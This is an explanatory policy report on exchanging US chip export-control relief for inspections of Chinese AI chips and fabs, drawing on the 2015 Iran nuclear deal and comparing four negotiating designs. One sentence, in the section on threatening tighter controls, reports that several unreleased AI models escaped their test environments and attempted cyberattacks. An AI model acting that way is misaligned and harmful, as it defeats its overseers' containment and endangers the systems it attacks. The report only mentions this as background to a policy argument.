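# Trading Chip Export-Control Relief for Verification Access in China

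## Chip export controls and what the bargain would exchange

Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Netherlands and Japan also restrict exports of the machines. In an agreement to limit AI, China could receive export-control relief, meaning any loosening of the rules that keep chips, chipmaking tools, parts, services or rented computing from reaching it. In return, it would give verification access, meaning the records, monitoring and site visits that let others check whether it is keeping the agreement.

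Suppose Washington licensed 200,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips a year for China, in quarterly lots of 50,000. In return, China would register the identity, owner and location of every advanced AI chip on its territory. It would also let inspectors install cameras and wafer counters in the fabs (chip factories) that make its own AI chips, and accept a dozen visits a year to sites of the inspectors' choosing. Each new lot would ship after inspectors had confirmed that the previous lot was where the registry listed it. A trade in tools would be similar. Washington might allow spare parts for one class of older lithography machine in return for meters on every machine of that class. These numbers are illustrative. The usual model for such a trade is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which exchanged sanctions relief for limits and inspections.

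### Who makes the chips and who licenses the machines

Companies such as Nvidia in California and Huawei in Shenzhen design AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's chips, and Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, in Shanghai. In the chip factory, a lithography scanner projects the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer one layer at a time, while other machines deposit, etch and clean the layers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners that can print the finest patterns in a single exposure. SMIC uses ASML's older deep-ultraviolet immersion scanners and exposes the critical layers several times, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

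The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate that market.

The US government has the broadest authority over these goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, licenses exports of American chips and chipmaking tools. Under the foreign direct product rule, it also claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with American technology, which is how it controls Korean HBM. The Dutch government decides whether ASML can export its scanners. Japan has required export licences since 2023 for 23 kinds of chipmaking tool, including some made by Tokyo Electron and Nikon. An American president could therefore offer H200s or HBM unilaterally, but would need the Dutch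 government's consent to offer scanners.

### What China may buy, rent and have serviced

The October 2022 rules set a ceiling on the chips China could buy and cut its advanced fabs off from American tools and engineers. *Back to the Future*, a mid-2025 note from the research firm Rhodium Group, called this strategy "freeze-in-place": the ceiling stays fixed while the frontier moves, even if Chinese firms start to make chips as good as the banned ones. BIS tightened the ceiling in 2023 and began to measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold was a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under that threshold. It had much less raw computing power but fast memory, so it suited running AI models better than training them. Controls on HBM followed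 only in December 2024, which Rhodium Group noted gave Chinese buyers time to stockpile it.

After several reversals since 2025, the performance ceiling is now far higher. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 limit. Bessent also described "a paucity of orders" from China, which he attributed to its effort to build its own chips. If he is right, a quota of H200s would secure less verification access than the chip's performance suggests, and Beijing might value chipmaking tools or HBM more.

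The rules on renting chips became stricter even as the ceiling on purchases rose. Chinese companies had been able to rent banned chips in data centres outside China because the controls applied to shipping a chip, not to using one over the internet. Under a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence for advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). That equals about 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a large Chinese customer across several buildings. Operators who already exceeded the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027,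 to obtain a licence.

The same rule requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on to China, but exempts most sales to American-owned companies in those countries. It also gives foreign fabs fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not a controlled data-centre chip. And it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's January 2025 plan for worldwide licensing, which the Trump administration had never enforced. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), the Commerce Department then, on 23 November, blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American AI computing to Chinese customers, and six other Southeast Asian entities.

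Servicing is the least settled part. US rules bar American companies from maintaining tools in China's advanced fabs, but Rhodium Group reported in mid-2025 that ASML and Tokyo Electron were still servicing machines that SMIC used to make advanced chips. It also reported that BIS had drafted a measure to force Japan and the Netherlands to match the US restrictions. None of the changes Morrison Foerster lists in the November 2026 rule concerns tool servicing.

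| Item | Position in early December 2026 | Who licenses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips | H200 under licence; nothing more advanced | Washington |
| Computing rented abroad | No licence up to 12,000,000 TPP per data centre or linked group; licence above that | Washington |
| HBM sold separately | Licence, which BIS normally refuses | Washington |
| EUV scanners | None; ASML has never delivered one to China | The Hague |
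| Immersion scanners | Licence | The Hague; Tokyo for Nikon's advanced models |
| Other advanced tools | American tools closed to advanced fabs; licence for Japanese ones | Washington, Tokyo |
| Servicing at advanced fabs | Closed to American firms; ASML and Tokyo Electron still active in mid-2025 | Washington, The Hague, Tokyo |

### Why a limit on AI needs a count of chips

The case for an agreement starts with concern about the speed of AI development. AI companies already use AI to help build its successors, and some expect models to do this soon without people, which is known as recursive self-improvement. Rhodium Group says that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and many advocates of tough controls consider this dangerous enough to justify pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast the most capable systems advance. In their view, the United States can safely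 slow down only if China does too, so Washington should tighten controls as far as it can. But China could also slow down by agreement, and the United States would then need a way to verify that it had.

Computing power is the most practical thing to check, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for months in buildings with large power supplies. Nobody can inspect an idea for a better training method, and a thief can copy a finished model onto a disk. One H200 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 100,000 of them running for 90 days at 40 per cent of their top speed would complete roughly 3 × 10^26 operations. An agreement that capped training runs at 10^26 operations would therefore do little to limit training if one party had 100,000 chips that the others did not know about.

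Inspectors would therefore want to know a country's installed base, the total computing power of its AI chips in working order, and to keep that figure up to date:

installed base now = installed base at the start + legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic production − chips retired or sent abroad

An estimate of China's computing power adds up its legally imported, smuggled and domestically made chips, and a newer chip counts for more than an old one because it is more powerful. Legal imports are easy to count, since Nvidia knows what it has sold. Smuggled chips are hard to find, though each has a serial number from its maker. Counting domestic production depends most on China's cooperation. The estimate excludes computing rented abroad, but data-centre operators have records of it.

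Rhodium Group reported that sources inside the US government put Huawei's 2025 capacity at 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips, while others projected 700,000 or more. They disagreed partly because Huawei had secretly used two little-known Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, to order processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) from TSMC, which knew how many dies it had made but not who would end up with them. Forecasts are also uncertain. Assuming Washington enforces its controls strictly, Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 the United States would have 17 times the computing power available to Chinese firms if China's own chip production grows slowly, and 5 times if it grows fast.

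Analysts outside China mostly estimate its chip production from what foreign suppliers have sold it. ASML knows how many scanners it has delivered and roughly how many wafers each can process in an hour. Sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) provide a second check. An H200 carries six stacks of HBM, so a known supply of stacks sets an upper limit on the number of chips that can use them. Neither method gives an exact count, because output also depends heavily on yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. For example, a fab that processes 5,000 wafers a month with 60 large dies on each would start 3.6 million dies a year. It would produce 720,000 good dies if a fifth of them worked and 1.8 million if half did, so an outsider who knew the exact number of wafers could still be wrong by a million dies.

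Even these upper limits weaken as Chinese companies such as Naura and AMEC supply more of the tools. ASML has no delivery records for Chinese scanners, and SK Hynix has none for Chinese HBM. The limits will weaken at different times. A production line cannot run faster than its slowest step, so ASML's sales will still cap the output of advanced Chinese fabs as long as they depend on ASML for lithography, even if their etching machines are Chinese. Once Chinese scanners can replace ASML's, the remaining evidence will be inside China, in the toolmakers' order books, the fabs' production logs and the machines themselves. Verification access would open these to inspectors. The need for that access grows as China becomes less dependent on foreign suppliers, but China's need for the relief offered in exchange shrinks.

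### What the two governments have discussed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in 2026, in the same forum where they negotiate tariffs. The first talks took place in September during a round of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The next round was scheduled for November, according to China's announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

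The channel is still largely undefined. Stan (2026) observed in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House had not said what would count as an incident. By mid-November nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent's plans for the dialogue were modest. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

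It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. President Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent afterwards reported one result on AI, that both leaders had agreed a human should always take part in major military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that a week later neither side had explained how this would work. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention the military pledge, chip controls or inspections. Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account refers to a session of the AI dialogue.

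No government has formally offered to loosen chip controls in exchange for inspections in China, and Beijing has not offered inspections in exchange for chips. The closest precedent for a trade is from July 2025, when Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the chips were a concession for Chinese rare earths, the metals used in magnets. Rhodium Group noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate weeks earlier that there would be no such exchange. H200 licences already come with some checks in China, but these are conditions on a sale and do not commit the Chinese state to anything.

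The Treasury, which leads the AI talks under Bessent, also helps to write the export controls, so the talks already involve the right officials. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule on rented computing, which was published days before Bessent left for Shenzhen. The obstacle is that other officials object to anything that resembles international oversight. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in September that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That position would be hard to reconcile with foreign inspectors in fabs if China asked for the same rights in the United States.

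Trump and Xi will probably meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among their unresolved disputes.

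## How the 2015 Iran deal exchanged sanctions relief for inspections

Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of July 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and open it to inspectors. In exchange, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union agreed to lift many of the sanctions that had cut Iran off from oil buyers and foreign banks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, checked whether Iran complied.

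The dispute was mainly about uranium enrichment. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb needs around 90. Centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders, raise the share step by step, and the machines that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. About nine-tenths of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches 20 per cent. The six powers therefore wanted to limit how many centrifuges Iran ran, how far it enriched uranium and how much uranium it kept.

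### The order of the exchange

The parties began with a smaller trade, an interim deal reached in November 2013. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent, began to dilute or convert its uranium enriched to 20 per cent, installed no more centrifuges and gave inspectors daily access to its enrichment plants. In return, the six powers eased sanctions on petrochemicals, gold and car parts, and released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen oil revenue in eight instalments over six months. Two of the instalments depended on IAEA confirmation that the dilution was on schedule. The main oil and banking sanctions stayed in force while negotiations continued.

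The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which annexes the JCPOA, sets out the main exchange as a series of named days. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 20 July 2015, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Adoption Day followed 90 days later, on 18 October. The United States issued sanctions waivers and the EU passed a regulation ending its own sanctions, but neither would take effect until the IAEA had reported.

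Iran then took its first nuclear steps under the deal, disconnecting about two-thirds of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges and shipping some 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. It also filled the core vessel of its Arak reactor with concrete, because the original design could have produced plutonium, the other material for a bomb. On 16 January 2016, known as Implementation Day, the IAEA verified these steps and the first round of sanctions relief took effect, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*.

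Each side kept the means to reverse what it had done. Iran stored its surplus centrifuges under IAEA monitoring at Natanz, its main enrichment site, instead of destroying them. The United States suspended its main sanctions laws by presidential waiver, so relief depended on whoever was president. It promised only to "seek" the laws' repeal from Congress in October 2023, eight years after Adoption Day.

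### What Iran limited and what inspectors could see

The limits lasted for different periods. Most ran from Implementation Day, while the procurement rules and snapback (the procedure for restoring UN sanctions) ran from Adoption Day.

| Subject | Terms | Planned end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 first-generation machines, all at Natanz | January 2026 |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 per cent | January 2031 |
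| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67 per cent, or the equivalent | January 2031 |
| Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | No uranium; up to 1,044 centrifuges for other uses or idle | January 2031 |
| Disputes over undeclared sites | 24 days from the request for access | January 2031 |
| Centrifuge rotors and bellows | Full inventory and surveillance | January 2036 |
| Uranium ore concentrate | Monitoring of all production and acquisitions | January 2041 |
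| Sensitive nuclear imports | Advance approval | October 2025 |
| Snapback | Return of earlier UN sanctions | October 2025 |

Inspectors could visit Natanz every day, and instruments there measured the enrichment level continuously. Electronic seals signaled whether anyone had opened stored equipment. Iran agreed to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors and give them long-term visas.

These measures covered known sites. To make a secret enrichment plant harder to supply, the deal also let inspectors follow all uranium ore concentrate, the powder that mills extract from ore, to the plant that converts it for enrichment. A secret plant would therefore have needed its own secret supply of uranium.

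To enrich uranium in secret, Iran would also have needed secret centrifuges, so the deal covered centrifuge parts. Iran had to list all its rotor tubes, which spin inside centrifuges, and its bellows, the flexible joints that let a long rotor spin without breaking. The list included parts inside finished centrifuges, and Iran had to report changes to it. Inspectors could count and number the parts. Iran also had to declare the machines that made them, such as flow-forming machines, which shape metal tubes, and filament-winding machines, which make tubes from carbon fibre. The IAEA could watch these machines continuously to check what Iran was making with them.

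Before requesting access to a place Iran had not declared, the IAEA had to explain its suspicion and ask Iran for clarification. This stage had no time limit. If the answer did not satisfy the IAEA, it could request access in writing. Iran and the IAEA then had 14 days to agree on access or another way of settling the matter. If they failed, the Joint Commission had 7 days to advise on what Iran should do, and Iran had 3 more days to do it. Iran, the six powers and the EU each had one vote on the commission, and five of the eight votes were enough, so the United States, the three European powers and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

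Iran imported listed nuclear items, and industrial items with nuclear uses, through a procurement channel. A government that wanted to let a company sell Iran such an item sent a proposal naming the exporter, the buyer, the intended use and the location. An Iranian authority had to certify the use. A working group of Iran and the six powers had up to 30 working days to decide, and any member could block the proposal. Two members could refer a blocked proposal to the Joint Commission, which had to decide unanimously. A recommendation counted as approved unless the Security Council rejected it within five working days.

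The channel also allowed checks after delivery. The IAEA could visit the places where Iran planned to use goods from the list of specifically nuclear items, and the exporting government could check how Iran used industrial goods. Trade was small, with only a few dozen proposals in the first several years.

### How snapback worked

Normally any of the Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto new sanctions. Russia or China could therefore have protected Iran after a breach. The negotiators avoided this by having the Council vote on whether to *continue* the relief:

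1. A participant that suspects a breach takes it to the Joint Commission, which has 15 days to resolve it.
2. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board or both then have another 15 days.
3. The commission has up to 5 days to consider the board's opinion.
4. If the complainant is still dissatisfied and considers the breach "significant non-performance", it can notify the Security Council.
5. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the relief. If no member proposes one within 10 days, the Council's president must.
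6. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again after the thirtieth day.

The deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, known as snapback, took about 65 days unless the parties extended a stage. Any one of the US, the UK and France could restore the sanctions by vetoing the Security Council resolution to continue the relief. Snapback did not cover US or EU sanctions, which each had to reimpose itself.

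Restoring sanctions through snapback was a poor response to small breaches, because Iran had stated in the JCPOA that it would treat their return "in whole or in part" as grounds to stop complying. A government that used snapback over a few extra kilograms of uranium risked losing the inspections.

### Compliance and relief, 2016 to 2018

The IAEA reported every quarter, and from January 2016 to May 2018 it found Iran within the main limits. Iran twice slightly exceeded the 130-tonne ceiling on heavy water, which some reactors need, and shipped some abroad to get back under it. US law required the administration to certify Iran's compliance every 90 days, and the Trump administration did so in April 2017, according to Iran Watch.

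Iran's oil exports roughly doubled within about a year, to more than 2 million barrels a day, and its economy grew by about 12 per cent in the year to March 2017. It also regained access to tens of billions of dollars in frozen reserves.

Investment and banking recovered much less. The United States had lifted mainly its secondary sanctions, which punish foreigners for dealing with Iran, and Americans still could not do most business there. A dollar payment between a French bank and an Iranian one would normally pass through New York, where it remained illegal. Large banks were also wary because BNP Paribas had agreed in 2014 to pay nearly $9 billion in penalties, partly over Iranian transactions. They worried too that companies they dealt with might secretly belong to the Revolutionary Guards, a part of Iran's armed forces still under US sanctions.

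In May 2016, Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London to assure them they could do legitimate business with Iran. HSBC's chief legal officer, a former US sanctions official, replied publicly that the bank had no intention of doing so. Iran could complain to a working group on sanctions relief, but the group had no power to make a bank lend. Iranian officials came to argue that Iran had met all its commitments but received only part of the benefit.

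### How the deal broke down

President Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored all the suspended US sanctions by November, although the IAEA had found no breach that would justify it. He objected to the deal's expiry dates, its lack of limits on missiles and Iran's conduct in the region. The European governments stayed in and set up a payments company, INSTEX, to keep some trade going, but it completed only one transaction. Iran's oil exports fell by more than three-quarters within about two years, then recovered considerably, mostly because Chinese refiners bought the oil.

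The US government kept some of the relief in place by renewing waivers for certain non-proliferation projects under the deal. The UN Secretary-General welcomed the renewal in a late 2022 report (United Nations, 2022).

Iran waited a year, then began to exceed the limits in stages. In July 2019 it passed the stockpile and enrichment ceilings, and that November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. It began enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

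The loss of monitoring was harder to reverse than the breaches. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the JCPOA's extra inspection measures, and in June 2022 it removed 27 IAEA cameras. The IAEA later said it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about centrifuges, rotors, bellows and ore concentrate, meaning it could no longer work out current inventories from its last verified count. New cameras could not show what Iran had made in the meantime.

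The United States made the first attempt at snapback in August 2020, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant even though it had left the deal. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members disagreed, and UN sanctions did not return.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had never left the deal, began the 30-day procedure on 28 August 2025. A resolution to continue the relief received only four of the nine votes it needed, and the old sanctions came back into force when the 30 days ended. Russia and China refused to recognise them. Their refusal did not stop the legal procedure, but it weakened the effect of the sanctions because China was Iran's main oil customer.

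### Inspections and talks in late 2026

By then Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, in June 2025, and Iran had shut inspectors out of them. A second, longer war began in February 2026 and ended that June with a memorandum. Under its terms, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one* (Hussain, 2026) cites analysts who saw the memorandum as a return to the old exchange of nuclear limits for sanctions relief.

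The memorandum has not brought inspectors back to the bombed sites. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the quarter before the November meeting of the IAEA's board. The United States and the three European powers told the board that the agency had been unable to track Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the 2025 attacks. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on the day the bombing began.

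In September the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China among those opposed. Both have vetoes, so the Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador told the board that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". President Masoud Pezeshkian said later that month that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran's safeguards agreement already obliges it to admit inspectors, but Tehran now treats that access as something to trade.

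U.S.-Iran talks in September yielded little, as Ravid (2026) reported in *U.S.-Iran talks yield little, raising odds of renewed combat*. Vice President JD Vance later proposed direct talks. On 31 October Iran's foreign minister called the approach positive but saw no need to meet the Americans yet. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vance to focus on domestic issues, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

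### What critics objected to

Critics had argued since 2015 that the deal only delayed the problem, because once the main limits expired, Iran could legally build an industrial enrichment programme and would be much closer to a bomb if it chose to make one. Defenders replied that Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons had no end date, that ordinary IAEA inspections would continue, and that the powers would have ten to fifteen years to negotiate something further. The deal broke down before either argument could be tested, because the United States left years before the main enrichment limits were due to expire. But two earlier expiry dates influenced events. The United States tried snapback in 2020 after failing to extend an arms embargo that was about to lapse, and the Europeans used it seven weeks before the snapback procedure expired.

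Missiles were a clearer omission. The resolution only "called upon" Iran to avoid work on missiles designed to carry nuclear warheads, and Iran said none of its missiles were designed for that. Defenders of the deal argued that Iran would have refused limits on its conventional missiles, and that any missile is less dangerous without a nuclear warhead. They were probably right about what Iran would accept, but the omission gave opponents in Washington a reason to reject a deal that Iran was complying with.

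Critics also said that 24 days would give Iran time to clean up a suspect site. Defenders answered that uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove. The evidence partly supports both. In early 2019, inspectors found uranium particles at a warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran, months after Iran had emptied it. But testing explosives or making centrifuge parts need not leave uranium behind. In January 2020, the IAEA used its ordinary inspection powers to request access to two other undeclared sites, and Iran kept inspectors out until late August and September.

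### What carries over to chips

The same sequence would suit a chip agreement. It could begin with a small exchange, as in 2013. Both governments would then prepare their legal orders before inspectors verified China's first steps, which might be a complete chip registry and cameras in its fabs. Relief would take effect on the day the inspectors reported, so neither government would have to wait long for the other to act.

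The closest parallel to monitoring chipmaking tools is the surveillance of centrifuge parts. Centrifuges cannot work without rotors, which can be counted and are made by relatively few specialised machines, such as flow-forming machines. High-bandwidth memory and processor dies play a similar role in AI chips, and lithography scanners resemble the flow-forming machines. Inspectors could number the scanners and record how many wafers passed through each one. Watching the tools is more practical than tracking the chips, because the chips are far more numerous than Iran's centrifuges were.

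Iran's case also shows how quickly such a count becomes unreliable when monitoring stops. Because outsiders cannot estimate yield well, losing access to one large fab for a year could add an error of about a million dies to inspectors' estimate of China's installed base.

The Iran deal's procurement channel could be a model for handling spare parts and tools from several countries. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan could review each export together, require a stated location for the item and check it there afterwards. But a single busy fab might order more parts in a month than Iran's channel handled in years. Reviewers would need to approve routine parts in advance and examine only the important ones, since a six-week wait for each pump would stop production.

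Checks on secret sites would be harder because chips leave no equivalent of uranium particles, and a company could remove servers from a building in a few nights. The power lines and cooling equipment would remain, but they would not prove which chips had been there. A 24-day limit that was tolerable for uranium would be too long for an undeclared data centre. Inspectors would also start without the IAEA's decades of experience or a treaty like the one that already obliged Iran to accept inspections.

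Sanctions relief is also easier to reverse than chip deliveries. Washington could stop Iran's bank transfers and oil sales within months, but chips already delivered would keep working. One JCPOA concession, permission to buy passenger aircraft, was similarly hard to reverse once the planes were delivered. Iran Air ordered about 200 from Airbus, Boeing and ATR, and had received 16 when US sanctions returned in August 2018. It kept those 16 and lost the rest. Under a chip agreement, China could likewise expel the inspectors and keep every H200 already delivered.

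Snapback would not work against China, because there are no UN sanctions on Chinese chips to restore and China could veto new ones. The underlying idea could still be useful, because the United States and its allies could write licences that expire unless they all agree to renew them. Each country would have to enforce the expiry under its own law, and China could pressure each one separately.

China also has more ways to retaliate than Iran had. Iran could respond to losing sanctions relief mainly by enriching more uranium and restricting inspectors. China could do the equivalent by making more chips in unmonitored fabs, and it could also withhold rare earths that American and allied manufacturers need. Judging by its few H200 orders, China may need the relief less than Iran needed to sell oil.

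## Four ways to link export controls to an agreement with China

Washington could handle its export controls in four ways when negotiating an AI agreement with China. It could loosen them in exchange for verification access, or threaten to tighten them unless China signs. It could help found a group of countries that sell chips and chipmaking tools only to members that accept monitoring. Or it could leave the controls as they are and discuss AI safety separately. Supporters of these options disagree mainly about how much China wants the restricted chips and tools, and how long it will keep wanting them.

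### Relief as payment

This design is the closest to the Iran deal. The two governments would divide access and relief into matching instalments, starting with the concessions each side finds easiest to make. China might hand over a chip registry, and once inspectors had checked a sample of it, Washington would license a first lot of H200s. China might then allow cameras in a fab in exchange for spare parts for its older scanners, and wider inspections in exchange for HBM. Small instalments limit what either side can lose. If the yearly quota were 200,000 H200s and China expelled the inspectors after receiving 50,000, Washington could still withhold the other 150,000.

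Chinese officials have wanted to discuss such a trade since at least 2024, when the two governments held their first AI talks in Geneva. According to Singer (2026), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the American delegation brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese delegation brought foreign-policy experts who hoped to get the controls lifted. He argues that Washington should reject any trade of chips for safety, as it did then. But the trade he opposes would exchange chips for Chinese commitments to stronger safety measures. Those would be harder to verify than a chip registry, because outsiders could visit the buildings a registry lists but would struggle to check whether a company was testing its models carefully.

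The Trump administration has already traded export-control relief for money. In December 2025 the president announced that Nvidia and other American companies could sell high-end chips to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue, according to *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Beijing reportedly planned to limit purchases of some of the chips and keep them out of its subsidy programmes. A few months earlier, China's internet regulator had again told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*.

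The main difficulty with payment is that a government that tells its companies not to buy American chips is unlikely to open its fabs to get more of them. Rhodium Group saw the same problem in the H20 sales of 2025, when the administration hoped to keep China dependent on American technology but Beijing was trying to end that dependence.

Supporters of exchanging relief for access can answer that Washington should offer something China cannot yet make well, such as HBM or better scanners. Beijing would probably value those more, but they would also do the most to increase China's own chip production, so Washington would be much less willing to allow their export. Spare parts and servicing for older scanners may be the most promising compromise, because fabs need them continuously and Washington could cut off the supply.

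### A threat to tighten the controls

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, would use the controls as a threat. They wrote in October 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower AI development and several unreleased models had escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib 2026), they argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding back China's AI development, to get a deal that limits both countries. Under this exchange, which they call throttling for pacing, Washington would give up the threat and slow its own companies, and China would slow too.

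Their premise about second place follows from how pacing works. If American models are eight months ahead at signing and the agreement lets both countries advance at the same rate, American models will still be eight months ahead when it expires. By signing, China would give up the chance it now has of closing that gap.

Some invented scores show how a threat of tighter controls could change Beijing's decision. Suppose Beijing values racing under today's controls at 50 out of 100, pacing from second place at 40, and racing under the tightest possible controls at 30. It would refuse the pacing deal today, but would sign if it believed refusing would bring the tightest controls. A deal that let China catch up might be worth 60, and Beijing would sign it without any threat.

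If China would refuse permanent second place whatever the pressure, as Goldstein and Salib suggest, a threat alone cannot produce an agreement. The terms would also have to leave China a way to catch up. That would be a larger concession than any chip licence, since American officials usually defend the controls as a way to keep the United States ahead.

The method would have four steps:

1. Washington announces which controls it will tighten and by what date.
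2. It offers an agreement that would limit American developers as well as Chinese ones.
3. If China signs and admits inspectors, Washington drops the planned measures.
4. If the date passes without a deal, the measures take effect.

Washington has already used many of its possible threats, including cutting off EUV scanners and separate HBM sales, which existing controls block. It could still cancel H200 licences, lower the ceiling on rented computing, pursue smugglers harder and stop the servicing of tools in advanced fabs, which may matter most. According to Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, China's own immersion scanners were not ready for production in late October 2026, but American and allied servicing was speeding their progress. He argues that existing US rules already provide a response. If so, Washington would not need to write a new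 rule, though it would still want Dutch and Japanese help.

China can make threats too. In autumn 2025 Washington extended its controls to unlisted subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and Beijing retaliated by restricting rare-earth exports. On 30 October the two governments suspended both measures, as TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) describes. Goldstein and Salib could fairly cite this as evidence that Beijing will bargain over export controls, but Washington gained only the removal of a restriction that its own rule had provoked. Admitting inspectors to Chinese fabs would be a much larger concession, and nothing in the episode suggests that a threat would secure it.

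The threat would also weaken. In the invented example, better Chinese tools might raise the value of racing under the tightest controls from 30 to 45. China would then prefer racing to pacing from second place, whatever Washington did.

Goldstein and Salib used to recommend a gentler approach. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argued that collaboration was the rational American response after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's o1. A month later, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) urged both governments to back a single laboratory. Goldstein and Salib still want the two countries to cooperate, but now think Washington must be ready to apply pressure.

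### Membership

Under a membership design, only countries that accept monitoring can buy chips and tools from other members. China's role is very different in the two most developed versions.

#### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition founded and led by the United States and China, which would be the first two members of its governing council. The proposal is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be kept in monitored buildings.

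That last limit would make hidden training very slow. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them at 40 per cent of top speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, although they could reach 10^22 in under three weeks.

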